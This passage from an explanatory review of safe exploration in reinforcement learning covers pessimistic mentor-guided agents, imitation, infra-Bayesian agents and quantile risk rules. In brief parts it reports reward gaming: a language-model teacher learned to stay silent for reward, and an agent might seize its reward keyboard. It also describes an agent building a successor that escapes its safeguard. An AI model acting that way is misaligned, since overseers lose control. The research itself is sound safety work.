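With β at 0.9, the agent gives up a 70% chance of doubling its reward forever because it might lose a single step's reward. The agent uses an environment's weight only to decide whether to keep it, so an unlikely environment that it keeps counts as much as a likely one.

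The agent is pessimistic about which environment it is in, but not about chance events within an environment. If an action leads to heaven with probability 70% and to hell otherwise within one environment, its value in that environment is 0.7. Suppose instead that the agent assigns 70% probability to a deterministic environment where the action leads to heaven, and 30% to one where it leads to hell. The action then has a pessimistic value of 0 for any β of 0.7 or more.

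### When it asks the mentor

The pessimistic agent defers according to how much reward it may be missing, whereas Mentee defers according to how much it expects to learn. The pessimistic agent draws one environment and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates the value of following that mentor in that environment. It defers if this sampled value exceeds its own best pessimistic value by more than a random margin. For example, if the sampled value is 0.9, the pessimistic value is 0.5, and the margin is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2, the agent defers with probability 20%.

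The agent also defers whenever the pessimistic value of every policy is 0. At the two doors, an agent that considers both environments equally likely and has a β of at least 0.5 keeps both. Each door leads to hell in one of them, so the agent is certain to defer.

This second rule could keep the agent asking forever. Cohen and Hutter prevent that by assuming that the agent's actual rewards never fall below some positive minimum, although the agent still treats a reward of 0 as possible.

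The paper proves that, for any β below 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually reaches at least the value of the mentor's policy, and the probability of deferring to the mentor tends to zero. Both results hold with probability 1, provided that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the agent's candidates.

The reasoning resembles the argument for Mentee. If the mentor's policy remained better, the sampled value would keep exceeding the pessimistic one, and the agent would keep deferring until all the environments it kept were nearly accurate about that policy. The policy's pessimistic value would then be close to its true value, and the agent would choose that policy or one it rated at least as highly. This guarantee also starts from the agent's current situation, and it doesn't limit how long the agent takes.

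### The safety theorem

In the safety theorem, an event happens when somebody takes an action that completes it, such as the robot's step over the ledge. The theorem covers any event that a program can recognise within chosen limits on time and memory. As β approaches 1, the probability that the agent's own choice ever makes such an event happen for the first time tends to zero. The designer doesn't have to describe the event or know that it is possible.

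The proof uses an environment that is identical to the true one until the event happens and is hell from then on. It can be called the event's hell twin.

1. A program for the hell twin simulates the true environment and checks after each action whether the event has happened. The agent's candidates include every environment that a program can compute within the chosen limits, so they include the twin.
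2. Until the event happens, the twin and the true environment make the same predictions. Their weights therefore rise and fall together.
3. If the twin's weight is above 1 − β, the agent must be keeping it, because the other environments together weigh less than β.
4. Any plan that begins by causing the event is worth 0 in the twin, so its pessimistic value is 0. The agent chooses a plan with a higher pessimistic value or, if there is none, asks the mentor.

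The proof can fail only if an unlucky run of observations lowers the weight of the true environment, and the twin's weight with it. The probability that the true environment's weight ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1 in 100, and the same holds for any other fraction. Therefore

probability of failure ≤ (1 − β) / (starting weight of the hell twin)

If the twin starts with a weight of 0.001 and the designer wants a failure probability of at most 1%, then 1 − β can be at most 0.00001, so β must be at least 0.99999.

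This 1% covers every event whose twin starts with at least that weight, because these events all depend on the same piece of bad luck. But the weights of all environments add up to 1, so at most a thousand events can have twins with that much weight.

The guarantee also depends on when a program can recognise the danger. If it can recognise only the robot hitting the ground, the robot may already be falling when every plan looks worthless and the agent asks the mentor, who can't help by then. The agent can be relied on to stop the robot at the ledge only if a program within the limits can recognise the fatal step when the robot takes it.

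### What the guarantee costs

A starting weight of 0.001 corresponds to a program of about 10 bits, which is far too short to describe a realistic world. If the twin takes 100 bits, the same 1% guarantee requires 1 − β to be at most about 8 × 10⁻³³. The agent then keeps a huge number of improbable environments, including hells that have nothing to do with any real danger. It will often find that every plan is worthless in one of them and ask for help. Cohen and Hutter prove that this happens only finitely often, but they don't give a limit on how many times.

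They suggest letting the mentor choose the first N actions and using the agent's beliefs after that period as its prior, so that β doesn't have to be as close to 1. Suppose the true environment starts with a weight of 2⁻⁹⁰, and its hell twin, which takes ten more bits to describe, starts with 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The ratio between the two weights doesn't change during the mentor's actions, so if the true environment has nearly all the weight afterward, the twin has about 0.001. A β of 0.99999 is then enough again.

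How many actions this takes depends on how soon the rival environments make wrong predictions. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes the two extremes for a similar learner. If every step rules out about half of the rival models, the weight of the true one nearly doubles each time, and 90 doublings take it from 2⁻⁹⁰ to 1. If each step rules out only one model among many, the weight hardly rises. Environments that differ from the true one only after some unprecedented event lose no weight during this period, which is also why the safeguard still works afterwards.

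### The coin-flip example

Cohen and Hutter wondered whether a large enough β would make the agent indistinguishable from its mentor. They found a counterexample in which the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0.5, so the mentor's policy has a value of 0.75.

The agent has to match that value in the long run, and alternating between heads and tails isn't quite enough. With a discount of 0.9, alternating is worth only about 0.737 whenever tails comes next, because the lower reward comes first. The agent must therefore choose heads more than half the time, whatever β is. For this discount, the proof shows that the long-run share of heads is at least 51%.

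Suppose an observer starts with even odds between a fair coin and one that lands heads 51% of the time, and raises an alarm once it is 99% sure that the coin is biased. If the mentor made every choice, the probability of an alarm would be at most about 1%. With the agent in control, the observer is certain to raise the alarm eventually.

A simple program can recognise the alarm, so the safety theorem applies to it. If β is high enough, the agent probably won't choose the head that triggers the alarm. The alarm still comes, so the mentor probably chooses that head. By then the agent has chosen so many heads that one ordinary toss by the mentor is enough to trigger the alarm.

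Harm can build up from familiar steps in the same way. Suppose a mentor once poured a litre of solvent down a drain and the agent now does so every day. Each litre has a precedent, but "the total has reached 1,000 litres" is a new event. The theorem covers this event if a program can work out the total from the agent's history and the twin has enough weight. Even then, the agent may stop at 999 litres and the mentor may pour the last one. If the history contains no sign of the total, the theorem gives no protection. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* raises a related question about its own agent: whether mentors can be relied on to avoid bad events when they inherit the results of other policies' actions.

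### The dogmatic prior as a safeguard

The hell twin is built the same way as the punishing environment in a dogmatic prior. This construction is a defect in AIXI because it can keep the agent on a bad policy forever, but Cohen and Hutter use it as a safeguard.

A pessimistic agent needs much less belief in a punishing environment than AIXI does to avoid an action. In the earlier example, the dogmatic prior put 91% of AIXI's belief in the punishing environment. If AIXI gave it only 0.002%, the value of the forbidden action would fall by at most 0.00002. For a pessimistic agent with β = 0.99999, 0.002% is enough to reduce the action's pessimistic value to zero. An ordinary prior over computable environments already contains a hell twin for every event the theorem covers, so nobody has to add the threat deliberately.

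The pessimistic agent can't tell a groundless fear from a justified one any better than AIXI can, but its fears do less harm because, unlike AIXI, it has a mentor who can show it a better policy. The agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and the mentor can cause events that have never happened before. If the mentor causes such an event and the rewards continue, that single observation rules out the twin in which the event ends them.

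The agent may then cause the same event itself, even if the mentor was lucky. But its caution doesn't have to disappear at once, because the second and third occurrences are also new events, and each has a hell twin whose program must also count occurrences.

### Good novelty, and the agent's limits

The theorem applies equally to a new medical treatment and a new way of poisoning people, since both are unprecedented. Cohen and Hutter nevertheless expect the agent to outperform a human mentor. They argue informally that people often miss patterns that a careful observer could be 99% sure of, and that an agent with β at 0.99 could exploit them. But this argument assumes much less pessimism than their safety bound, which requires a β of 0.99999 even in the easy case above. At that level, the agent can rely on a pattern only if it is about 99.999% sure of it.

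Cohen and Hutter also describe a possible benefit of refusing to experiment. Suppose an operator types the agent's reward on a keyboard, and the agent is unsure whether its reward is the number typed or how satisfied the operator is. A Bayes-optimal agent might seize the keyboard to find out. A pessimistic agent that keeps both hypotheses sees little value in this, because seizing the keyboard would leave the operator unsatisfied, which means low reward under the second hypothesis. Cohen and Hutter say that such reassuring informal arguments need more rigour than the worrying ones.

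The theorem requires the true environment to be among the agent's candidates. If it isn't, the proof doesn't ensure that the agent keeps a hell twin that resembles the real world. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda make the corresponding assumption about the person their agent imitates, and accept that it is infeasible in many settings.

The agent also needs far too much computation. Cohen and Hutter's algorithm for approximating it considers every possible history up to its planning horizon in every environment it keeps. With two actions, two possible results of each, and a horizon of 459 steps, there are about 10²⁷⁶ histories. Cohen and Hutter say the agent is tractable only if its candidate environments are very simple.

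### Pessimistic imitation

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda apply the same idea to an agent that receives no reward and only tries to copy a demonstrator. The agent keeps the most probable models of the demonstrator, and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. Suppose it keeps two models. One gives left 60% and right 40%, and the other gives left 20% and right 80%. The agent then goes left with probability 20% and right with probability 40%, and asks the demonstrator to act the remaining 40% of the time.

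If the true model is among those the agent keeps, the probability that the agent itself picks an action is never higher than the probability that the demonstrator would pick it. Cohen and colleagues prove that the sum of the cubes of the agent's probabilities of asking, over an infinite lifetime, has a finite expected value, so it asks less and less. They also bound the probability of a bad event that would have been very unlikely under the demonstrator, and this bound doesn't require resetting the environment.

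In a toy problem, the imitator had to imitate a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. It had 531,441 models of the travel agent to choose from. Across 20 runs of 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which required a recommendation, it averaged 487 requests for help per run, and no client left. This is much better than the proved bounds, which the paper calls disappointing, but the list of models was certain to contain the true one.

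In the coin-flip example, an imitator would keep tossing the fair coin. It avoids the drift towards heads, but gives up the chance to do better than the person it copies.

### When an imitator limits a reward-seeking agent

Developers commonly train a base language model to predict human text, then train it further to earn reward while penalising departures from the base model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much evidence an observer would gain, on average, that the new policy rather than the base model was choosing the actions.

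*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this may fail if the base model is an ideal Bayesian imitator. The imitator can't rule out a demonstrator who behaves normally until some unprecedented event and then pursues reward whatever the consequences. This demonstrator is constructed like the hell twin, but here the construction permits dangerous behaviour. If such a demonstrator takes 20 more bits to describe than the real one, a reward-seeking agent can adopt the same behaviour after the event for a total penalty of about 20 bits, even if no human would act that way. More training data doesn't lower the risk much, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring.

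An experiment with Mixtral, an openly available language model, illustrated part of this argument. The trained agent played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. With a KL budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the agent learned to say nothing, because the student then also said nothing, and an empty reply reliably earned a reward of 0.5. With 10 nats it did this less consistently. A budget of 10 nats is enough for the agent to always behave in a way that the base model would in about one in 22,000 conversations. Another language model judged the base model a better teacher than the 20-nat agent in 89% of comparisons.

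The silent teacher example shows that an agent can use its budget early to switch to simple behaviour and then continue while using almost no more of it. The experiment didn't test what happens after an unprecedented event, and Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak to show the predicted failure exactly.

They propose using the pessimistic imitator as the base model. They prove that if the true demonstrator is among the models the imitator keeps, any policy within a given KL limit of the imitator is within the same limit of the demonstrator. They couldn't test this because they knew of no practical way to approximate the imitator. A group of separately trained models might be a start, but they hesitate to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the group covers every relevant hypothesis.

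### Pessimism through the reward scale

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* achieves a similar effect without looking for the worst environment. Its agent maximises expected value as AIXI does, but its prior allows for rewards as low as −L, even though real rewards always lie between 0 and 1. An agent that has learned to expect good rewards therefore sees little to gain and much to lose from trying something new.

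It hands control to a mentor whenever its best plan has an expected value of −1 or less. If the agent believes with probability p that it is about to receive −L forever, its expected value is at most

1 − (L + 1) × p

which reaches −1 when p = 2/(L + 1). With L = 30, a 6.5% belief is enough to make it yield. With L = 1,999, a belief of 0.1% is enough.

For a large enough L, the agent never causes a given event by its own choice until a mentor has done so. This holds with certainty, and the required L doesn't depend on how complex the true environment is. But each extra bit in the event's description doubles the required L, and the largest terms in the bound on the agent's losses grow at least as fast as the square of L. Ten extra bits raise those terms at least a millionfold.

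Unlike the 2020 agent, this one has a proven bound on how fast it learns. Ignoring constant and slowly growing factors, the number of steps on which it falls noticeably short of its best mentor grows no faster than T^(2/3), where T is the number of steps so far. To learn this fast, it also occasionally hands over to a randomly chosen mentor, for increasingly long periods. With a discount of 0.99, the schedule in the proof still gives mentors about 70% of the steps around step one million and about 4% around step one trillion.

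This agent can't be computed either, and it avoids beneficial new outcomes that its mentors can't achieve. The paper calls for experiments to test whether any setting of L is both safe and useful in practice. It also describes how the agent might get around the safeguard by building a successor that lacks the extended reward range. A mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

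## Acting cautiously without a mentor: abstention and worst-case beliefs

The pessimistic agent asks its mentor for help when every plan looks worthless. An agent without a mentor can decline to act, or judge each action by how badly it might turn out. Both rules keep it away from dangers, but they can also keep it from ever learning that an action is harmless.

### An agent that may decline to act

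In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study an agent that already has a policy for familiar situations and must decide when to use it. In each of T rounds, the agent observes an input of n numbers, then either commits, which means following the policy, or abstains. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0. Committing gives a reward of at most 1, with no lower limit.

An input's distance from the origin, where all n numbers are zero, measures how unfamiliar the input is. Committing at the origin gives a positive reward. The rewards for committing at any two inputs differ by at most a constant L times the distance between the inputs. If L is 1, the reward for committing at an input 10 units from the origin therefore can't be below -10.

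The agent sees the reward for committing only when it commits, so it learns nothing by abstaining. Its regret is measured against the better of the two actions in every round.

### Why caution is necessary, and when it fails

Standard bandit algorithms begin by trying every action once. Suppose committing on input x gives a reward of 1 − |x|, and the inputs come from a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose tails are so heavy that the average distance from its centre is infinite. About 6% of inputs are more than 10 units from the centre, 0.6% more than 100 and 0.06% more than 1,000. Each tenfold increase in distance makes an input a tenth as likely but the loss ten times as large, so every further factor of ten adds about 1.5 to the expected loss, without limit. An agent that commits in the first round whatever the input therefore has infinite expected regret. Abstaining for a fixed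 number of rounds first doesn't help, because the agent learns nothing while it abstains.

Caution can't always keep regret low. Suppose there are T rounds, every input lies at distance T, and committing gives a reward of either 1 everywhere or 1 minus L times the distance. With L = 1 and T = 1,000, a single commit adds 999 to regret if the reward falls with distance, and never committing gives a regret of 1,000 if it doesn't. The agent can't tell the two cases apart before it first commits, so if they are equally likely, its expected regret is at least 499.5 whatever it does. This minimum grows linearly with T.

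This resembles the two doors, except that the agent may refuse to choose, and refusing can be as bad as choosing the wrong door. The proof relies on inputs that lie further out as T grows, which a fixed input distribution rules out.

### Where the agent draws the line

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm has three rules.

1. Abstain whenever the input is outside a ball of radius ln T around the origin.
2. Divide the ball into small cubes, called bins, with sides of length T^(−1/(n + 2)).
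3. Commit in each bin until its average reward is so far below zero that neither noise nor variation within the bin could plausibly explain it. From then on, abstain in that bin.

With 500,000 rounds and inputs that are single numbers, the ball extends 13.1 units in each direction and contains about 2,080 bins. If L is 1, no commit inside the ball loses much more than 13. With noise of variance 1 and a standard confidence margin, the agent typically stops committing in a bin after two tries if the reward there averages −9, and after about 110 if it averages −1.

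The agent's caution comes entirely from the ball's boundary. Inside the ball, the agent is optimistic and tries every bin it encounters, stopping only when it has evidence of harm.

If the inputs are independent draws from any fixed distribution, the expected regret is at most of the order of

(L + σ²) × T^((n + 1)/(n + 2)) × (ln T)^(n + 1) + T × (probability that an input is at least ln T away)

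where σ measures the noise. The first part is the cost of learning inside the ball, and the second is the reward the agent may miss by abstaining outside it. Both grow more slowly than T, because a fixed distribution leaves less and less probability outside a growing ball.

The bound becomes useful only over very long runs. Leaving out constants, its first part for n = 1 exceeds T until about 24 million rounds. Until then, the bound is weaker than the guarantee for an agent that always abstains, which loses at most 1 per round. After a trillion rounds, this part is 7.6% of T for n = 1 but 21 times T for n = 2.

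The simulations were more encouraging. They used one-dimensional inputs, up to 500,000 rounds and ten runs per setting. Inputs came from either a Cauchy distribution or a normal distribution with variance 5. The reward for committing was either 1 for every input or 1 − |x|. The comparison included Lipschitz UCB1, a standard algorithm that also sorts inputs into bins but explores them regardless of distance.

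When committing always gave a reward of 1, both algorithms did well. When the reward fell with distance, UCB1 did well on normal inputs, which are rarely far out, but failed badly on Cauchy inputs. The farthest of 500,000 Cauchy inputs is typically about 460,000 units away, and committing there loses more than three times the roughly 140,000 that the best policy could gain in the entire run. The cautious algorithm did well in all four settings. Liaw and Plaut found no other risk-averse algorithm that would make a fair comparison, so the simulations show only that theirs beats a learner that takes no precautions.

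The algorithm must be given L, the noise level and T in advance, and the agent must always be able to abstain safely, which a car in the middle of a junction can't do. Liaw and Plaut also point out that no loss in their model is permanent in the way a trap is. Any given loss becomes a negligible share of the total if T is large enough.

### Choosing by the worst case

An agent that follows a worst-case rule doesn't need a safe way to do nothing. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Kosoy and others have developed since 2020, provides such a rule for agents with no good basis for assigning probabilities to some possibilities, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty.

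An infra-Bayesian agent has a set of probability distributions instead of just one. Like the pessimistic agent, it judges each policy by its lowest expected reward across the set and chooses the policy with the highest such value. The pessimistic agent selects its set by weight, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent's designer decides which possibilities to leave unweighted.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small working agent of this kind. One of their tests is a bandit with two arms that give a reward of 1 or 0. At every step, an unknown and possibly hostile mechanism sets each arm's chance of giving a 1, between 30% and 70% for arm 1 and between 40% and 80% for arm 2.

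The worst case is 0.3 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2, so the agent pulls arm 2 and can count on an average reward of at least 0.4. It never switches, even if arm 1 gives more reward for a thousand steps, because the mechanism could later lower arm 1's rewards. If the true chances of reward are 70% for arm 1 and 40% for arm 2, the agent loses an average of 0.3 per step forever. A Bayesian agent whose prior favours arm 1 can lose up to 0.5 per step. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2.

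### Updating without abandoning the plan

An infra-Bayesian agent can learn if its set of distributions allows it, but it can't just update each distribution and then look for the new worst case, because that could make it abandon a plan that was best by its own standard.

In a small example, a light turns green or red. After green, the agent chooses between a sure reward of 0.5 and a bet. After red, it has no choice to make.

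| Environment | Chance of green | What the bet gives | Reward after red |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0 | 1 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 0 |

Planning to bet on green is worth 0.9 in both environments. Planning to take the sure 0.5 is worth 0.95 in A and 0.45 in B. The bet has the better worst case, 0.9 against 0.45. But if the light turns green and the agent considers only what can still happen, the bet's worst case is 0, so the agent switches to the sure 0.5.

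The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by giving each environment a scale and an offset. The scale is the probability of what happened in that environment, and the offset is the expected reward from what could have happened but didn't. After green, A has a scale of 0.1 and an offset of 0.9, while B has a scale of 0.9 and an offset of 0. The bet is then worth 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 in A and 0.9 × 1 + 0 = 0.9 in B, the same as before the update, so the agent sticks to its plan.

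Planning for the worst case therefore doesn't always lead to the choice that looks safest at the moment. Here the agent makes a bet that might give it nothing, because in the environment where the bet fails, the agent would probably have seen red and received 1.

If the set contains only one distribution, that distribution is the worst case, so the agent behaves like an ordinary Bayesian agent. Aryal and colleagues confirmed this in four bandits, where the two agents' results were identical.

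### A high-paying arm that may be a trap

In Aryal and colleagues' main test of caution, the agent chooses between two arms. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. These are the only rewards in a safe world, but in a risky world each pull of the 0.7 arm may also bring a penalty of 1,000. The calculations below assume a 1% chance of this penalty per pull and runs of 100 pulls, which fits the published regrets.

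In a risky world, the better arm is worth 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 per pull on average, compared with 0.3 for the other arm. An agent that assigns probability q to the world being risky values the better arm at 0.7 − 10q. A Bayesian agent that knows which arm is better therefore chooses it if q is below 4%.

The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm is better, but none to whether the world is risky. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Thompson sampling and with a greedy Bayesian agent, which always takes the action with the highest expected reward.

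| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Its prior belief in a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
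| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent treats a good reward as a warning. At first, both arms look equally bad in the worst case, so it picks one at random. If it receives a 1, that arm is probably the better one. In a risky world the better arm is the trapped one, so the agent switches to the other. In the median run it pulls the trapped arm once and loses 9.6 as a result. Unlike Liaw and Plaut's agent, it can't abstain, so it has to make the first pull without knowing which arm is better.

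When most worlds are risky, a greedy Bayesian agent with the right prior does exactly as well as the worst-case rule. The rule helps only when the prior badly understates the danger. A Bayesian agent that starts with a 1% belief in a risky world keeps pulling the better arm until a catastrophe reveals the trap. Over 100 pulls, a 1% risk per pull gives a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe, which matches the rate in the table. Thompson sampling hardly changes this, because with the same prior it samples mostly safe worlds.

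In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent pulls the worse arm on about 99 of its 100 pulls. It never had a catastrophe there, but this small advantage doesn't make up for the lost reward. An agent that pulls the better arm until the first catastrophe loses about 609 on average in a risky world and almost nothing in a safe one. If 1% of worlds are risky, its average loss is about 6, compared with about 40 for the infra-Bayesian agent. The infra-Bayesian agent has the lower average loss only if more than 6% to 7% of worlds are risky.

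Aryal and colleagues motivate infra-Bayesianism with cases where the agent's hypotheses don't include the real world. The trap bandit doesn't test such cases, because every agent in it gives the true kind of world some prior probability, though for some agents it's only 1%.

### Caution that confirms itself

Song, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, study a rule that falls between averaging over environments and assuming the worst one. The agent ranks the environments it considers possible from worst to best by how well an action turns out in them, then values the action by its result at a chosen quantile. At the 0.1 quantile, the agent believes with at least 90% probability that the action will do at least that well. The agent is cautious at quantiles below 0.5 and optimistic at higher ones.

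This caution fades as the agent repeats an action. At level 0.1, the penalty for uncertainty averages about 0.13 standard deviations of the next state's value after 100 tries and about 0.013 after 10,000. The penalty doesn't shrink for actions the agent never takes.

Song and colleagues illustrate the consequence with two environments, G and B, which can be pictured as two versions of a building. In the entrance hall, the agent can stay for a reward of 0.5 per step, or spend one step without reward to walk into a side room, which is green in G and red in B. There, it can again stay for 0.5 per step or open a door. The door leads to heaven in G and to hell in B.

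The agent gives up only one step's reward to look into the side room and learn what is behind the door. In a red room, it can stay where it is and collect 0.5 per step.

Suppose the agent assigns 80% probability to G, uses a discount of 0.9, and has a fixed level of 0.1. It works backwards as follows.

1. Behind the door is heaven with probability 80% and hell with probability 20%. The point a tenth of the way up falls in hell, so opening the door is worth 0.
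2. Staying in the side room is worth 0.5, so either side room is worth 0.5.
3. Walking there costs a step, so it is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.
4. Staying in the hall is worth 0.5, so the agent stays.

The hall looks the same in both environments, so the agent keeps its 80% belief in G and repeats the same calculation forever. Song and colleagues call this a self-confirming trap. In environment G, the best policy is worth 0.9² = 0.81, so the agent's value is 0.31 too low at every step. After 1,000 steps, it has collected a total reward of 500 when it could have collected 998.

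A Bayes-optimal agent would look. It plans to open the door only in a green room, which gives it an expected value of 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.738. At this discount, it looks whenever its belief in G exceeds about 14%, while the fixed rule forbids this at any belief up to 90%.

The fixed rule doesn't account for how the colour of the room would change the agent's beliefs, but foresight alone wouldn't solve the problem. If the agent valued the complete plan of looking first and then deciding, it would still focus on environment B, where the plan gives 0.45 instead of 0.5, so it would refuse useful information to avoid losing a single step's reward.

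The same rule does some good in a companion example, where a risky action leads straight from the hall to a reward of 1 forever in G or −1 forever in B. With the same beliefs, the action's expected value is 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.54, slightly more than the 0.5 from staying, so an agent that averages over its beliefs takes it. If the environment is B, that agent falls short of the best value by 1.4. The cautious agent stays in the hall and falls short by at most 0.4. The fixed level makes the agent refuse in both examples, although only this one involves an irreversible action with an unknown outcome.

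### Letting caution expire

Song and colleagues propose to change the level over time. The agent makes a new plan after intervals of random length, which at a discount of 0.9 last ten steps on average. For its kth plan, it values each action in each state at the level

larger of 1 − δ × r × ln(2k)/√k and a fixed minimum

Here r is how often the agent has tried this action in this state, relative to the average over all states and actions. An untried action counts as tried once. The designer chooses δ, and a larger value prolongs the caution. With δ = 2 and a minimum of 0.1, the levels are:

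| Plan number | Tried a tenth as often as average | Tried as often as average | Tried twice as often as average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The agent therefore becomes optimistic first about the actions it has neglected. In the building, it stays in the hall for its first two plans, while the level is at its minimum. By the third plan, after about 20 steps, it has stayed so often that the level for untried actions reaches 0.39. This is above the 20% probability of hell, so the agent now treats opening the door as leading to heaven and sets out for it.

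This ends the self-confirming trap in environment G but makes B dangerous. The plan is to open the door in either room, because the agent made the plan using the beliefs it had in the hall. If the room turns out to be red, the agent has only a 10% chance of replanning before it reaches for the door. It therefore has an 18% chance of ending up in hell, by its own beliefs. A Bayes-optimal agent has no chance of ending up there, because it looks at the colour before deciding whether to open the door.

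Replanning after every step would prevent this fall if the agent's beliefs linked the room's colour to the door. The paper's algorithm treats the two as unrelated, because it learns about each state and action separately.

Song and colleagues prove that the expected regret, averaged over the agent's prior, grows roughly as the square root of the number of steps. One part of the bound is proportional to δ, so staying cautious for longer raises the bound. But as with asymptotic optimality, the comparison starts from the agent's current position, so it leaves out the lasting loss from a fall into hell. Song and colleagues state that their work isn't about safe exploration. The risk they consider comes from having too little data and disappears as data accumulate.

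Their main experiments fit this description. In RiverSwim, a chain of states with a tiny reward at one end and a large one at the other, fixed levels of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 all left the agent near its starting point when the chain had ten states. The changing level did better than a form of Thompson sampling, both there and in a grid with a shortcut that led into a hole 70% or 90% of the time. In the grid, a fixed level of 0.3 generally had lower regret than 0.5, but 0.1 could be worse than 0.3. An agent in a hole had a 20% chance of getting out at each step, so even serious mistakes were temporary.

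### What takes the mentor's place

Without a mentor, the agent relies on something its designer fixed beforehand, and gives up reward wherever the feared danger doesn't exist.

| Rule | A harmless case | Share of attainable reward given up | What replaces the mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstaining far from the familiar | Committing always gives 1, with Cauchy inputs and 500,000 rounds | About 5% | Fixed input distribution, limit on how fast reward can fall |
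| Worst case over safe and risky worlds | Safe world in the trap bandit | About 57% | Well-chosen set of possible worlds |
| Fixed level of 0.1 | Environment G in the building | About 50% | Nothing, so the agent never learns |
| Changing level | Environment G in the building | Little after the first 20 or so steps | Schedule, and mistakes that don't last |

The limit on how fast reward can fall keeps the abstaining agent's exploration safe, while the fixed distribution ensures that familiar inputs keep coming. Suppose the reward for committing suddenly drops to minus a million at any input more than 2 units from the origin. With no mentor to warn it about the drop, the agent would commit the first time it met such an input inside its ball, because it tries every bin at least once.

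The infra-Bayesian agent depends just as heavily on its set of possible worlds. Suppose the designer adds a third kind of world, in which the trap is on the lower-paying arm. For an agent that has worked out which arm pays more, the worst case is now 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 for the higher-paying arm and 0.3 − 10 = −9.7 for the other. The greedy rule from the experiment would then choose the higher-paying arm, which is the trapped one in the original risky world, so adding a danger to the set has made the agent less safe. An agent allowed to randomise would choose between the arms by tossing a fair coin, for a worst case of −4.5.

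The schedule contains no information about danger. It raises the level for a neglected action at the same rate whether a mistake would lose the agent one step or all future reward. Shortening the period of caution makes the agent discover a harmless side room sooner, but also open a deadly door sooner.

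## Safe exploration in practical reinforcement learning

The cautious agents of the previous section rely on whatever their designers fixed beforehand. So do robots that learn in the physical world, but their designers usually know a good deal about the robot and its surroundings. The builders of a planetary rover know how steep a slope it can climb, that the ground where it landed is flat, and roughly where it will end up if it drives forward. This knowledge may be enough for the rover to find out safely what lies behind the next ridge.

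In applied research, an agent explores safely if it respects a stated limit on harm while it is learning. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the wider field of safe reinforcement learning as learning policies with a high expected return in problems where the system must perform reasonably or respect safety constraints during learning, deployment or both. They divide its methods into two classes. The first changes what the agent maximises by adding a safety factor to the usual discounted sum. The worst-case and quantile rules of the previous section belong in this class. The second changes how the agent explores, using outside knowledge or a measure of risk.

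Most methods that bring in outside knowledge differ in what the designer must supply. Each method below gives the agent some of the advance knowledge that was missing at the two doors.

| What the designer supplies | When the agent may take an untested action |
|---|---|
| Beliefs about where actions lead | It can probably get back afterwards |
| A safe starting area and a limit on how quickly safety changes from place to place | Measurements nearby have certified the state it leads to |
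| A cost budget and a set of plausible models | The plan stays within budget in every model |
| A person who recognises a disaster in time | The person doesn't block it |
| A cautious policy that already works | That policy could still finish within the budget |

### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, kept the usual bonus for visiting poorly known states but restricted the agent to δ-safe policies. A policy is δ-safe if an agent recalled at a random moment could return to its starting point with probability at least δ, averaged over its beliefs about the environment.

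An agent can be certain that a way back exists and still not be safe, because it may not know which way to go. In one example, the way back is up in one environment and left in another, and the two environments are equally likely.

Averaging the possible environments before planning also gives the wrong answer. Suppose an agent can leave through a passage that has a 20% chance of being permanently blocked on the way back. In the averaged environment, each attempt to return succeeds with probability 80%, so an agent that keeps trying is certain to get home. In the actual environment, a blocked passage stays blocked, so the chance of getting home is 80% however often the agent tries.

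Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. The agent plans in the averaged environment but pays a penalty for each step with an uncertain result. For the passage, the penalty is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 per attempt, and the agent needs 1/0.8 = 1.25 attempts on average. It therefore estimates its chance of returning as

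1 − 1.25 × 0.32 = 0.6

This is lower than the true 80%, so an agent that had to be 70% sure of getting back from the far side would refuse to go. The approximation makes the agent miss some safe opportunities, but it never understates the risk if the agent's beliefs are right.

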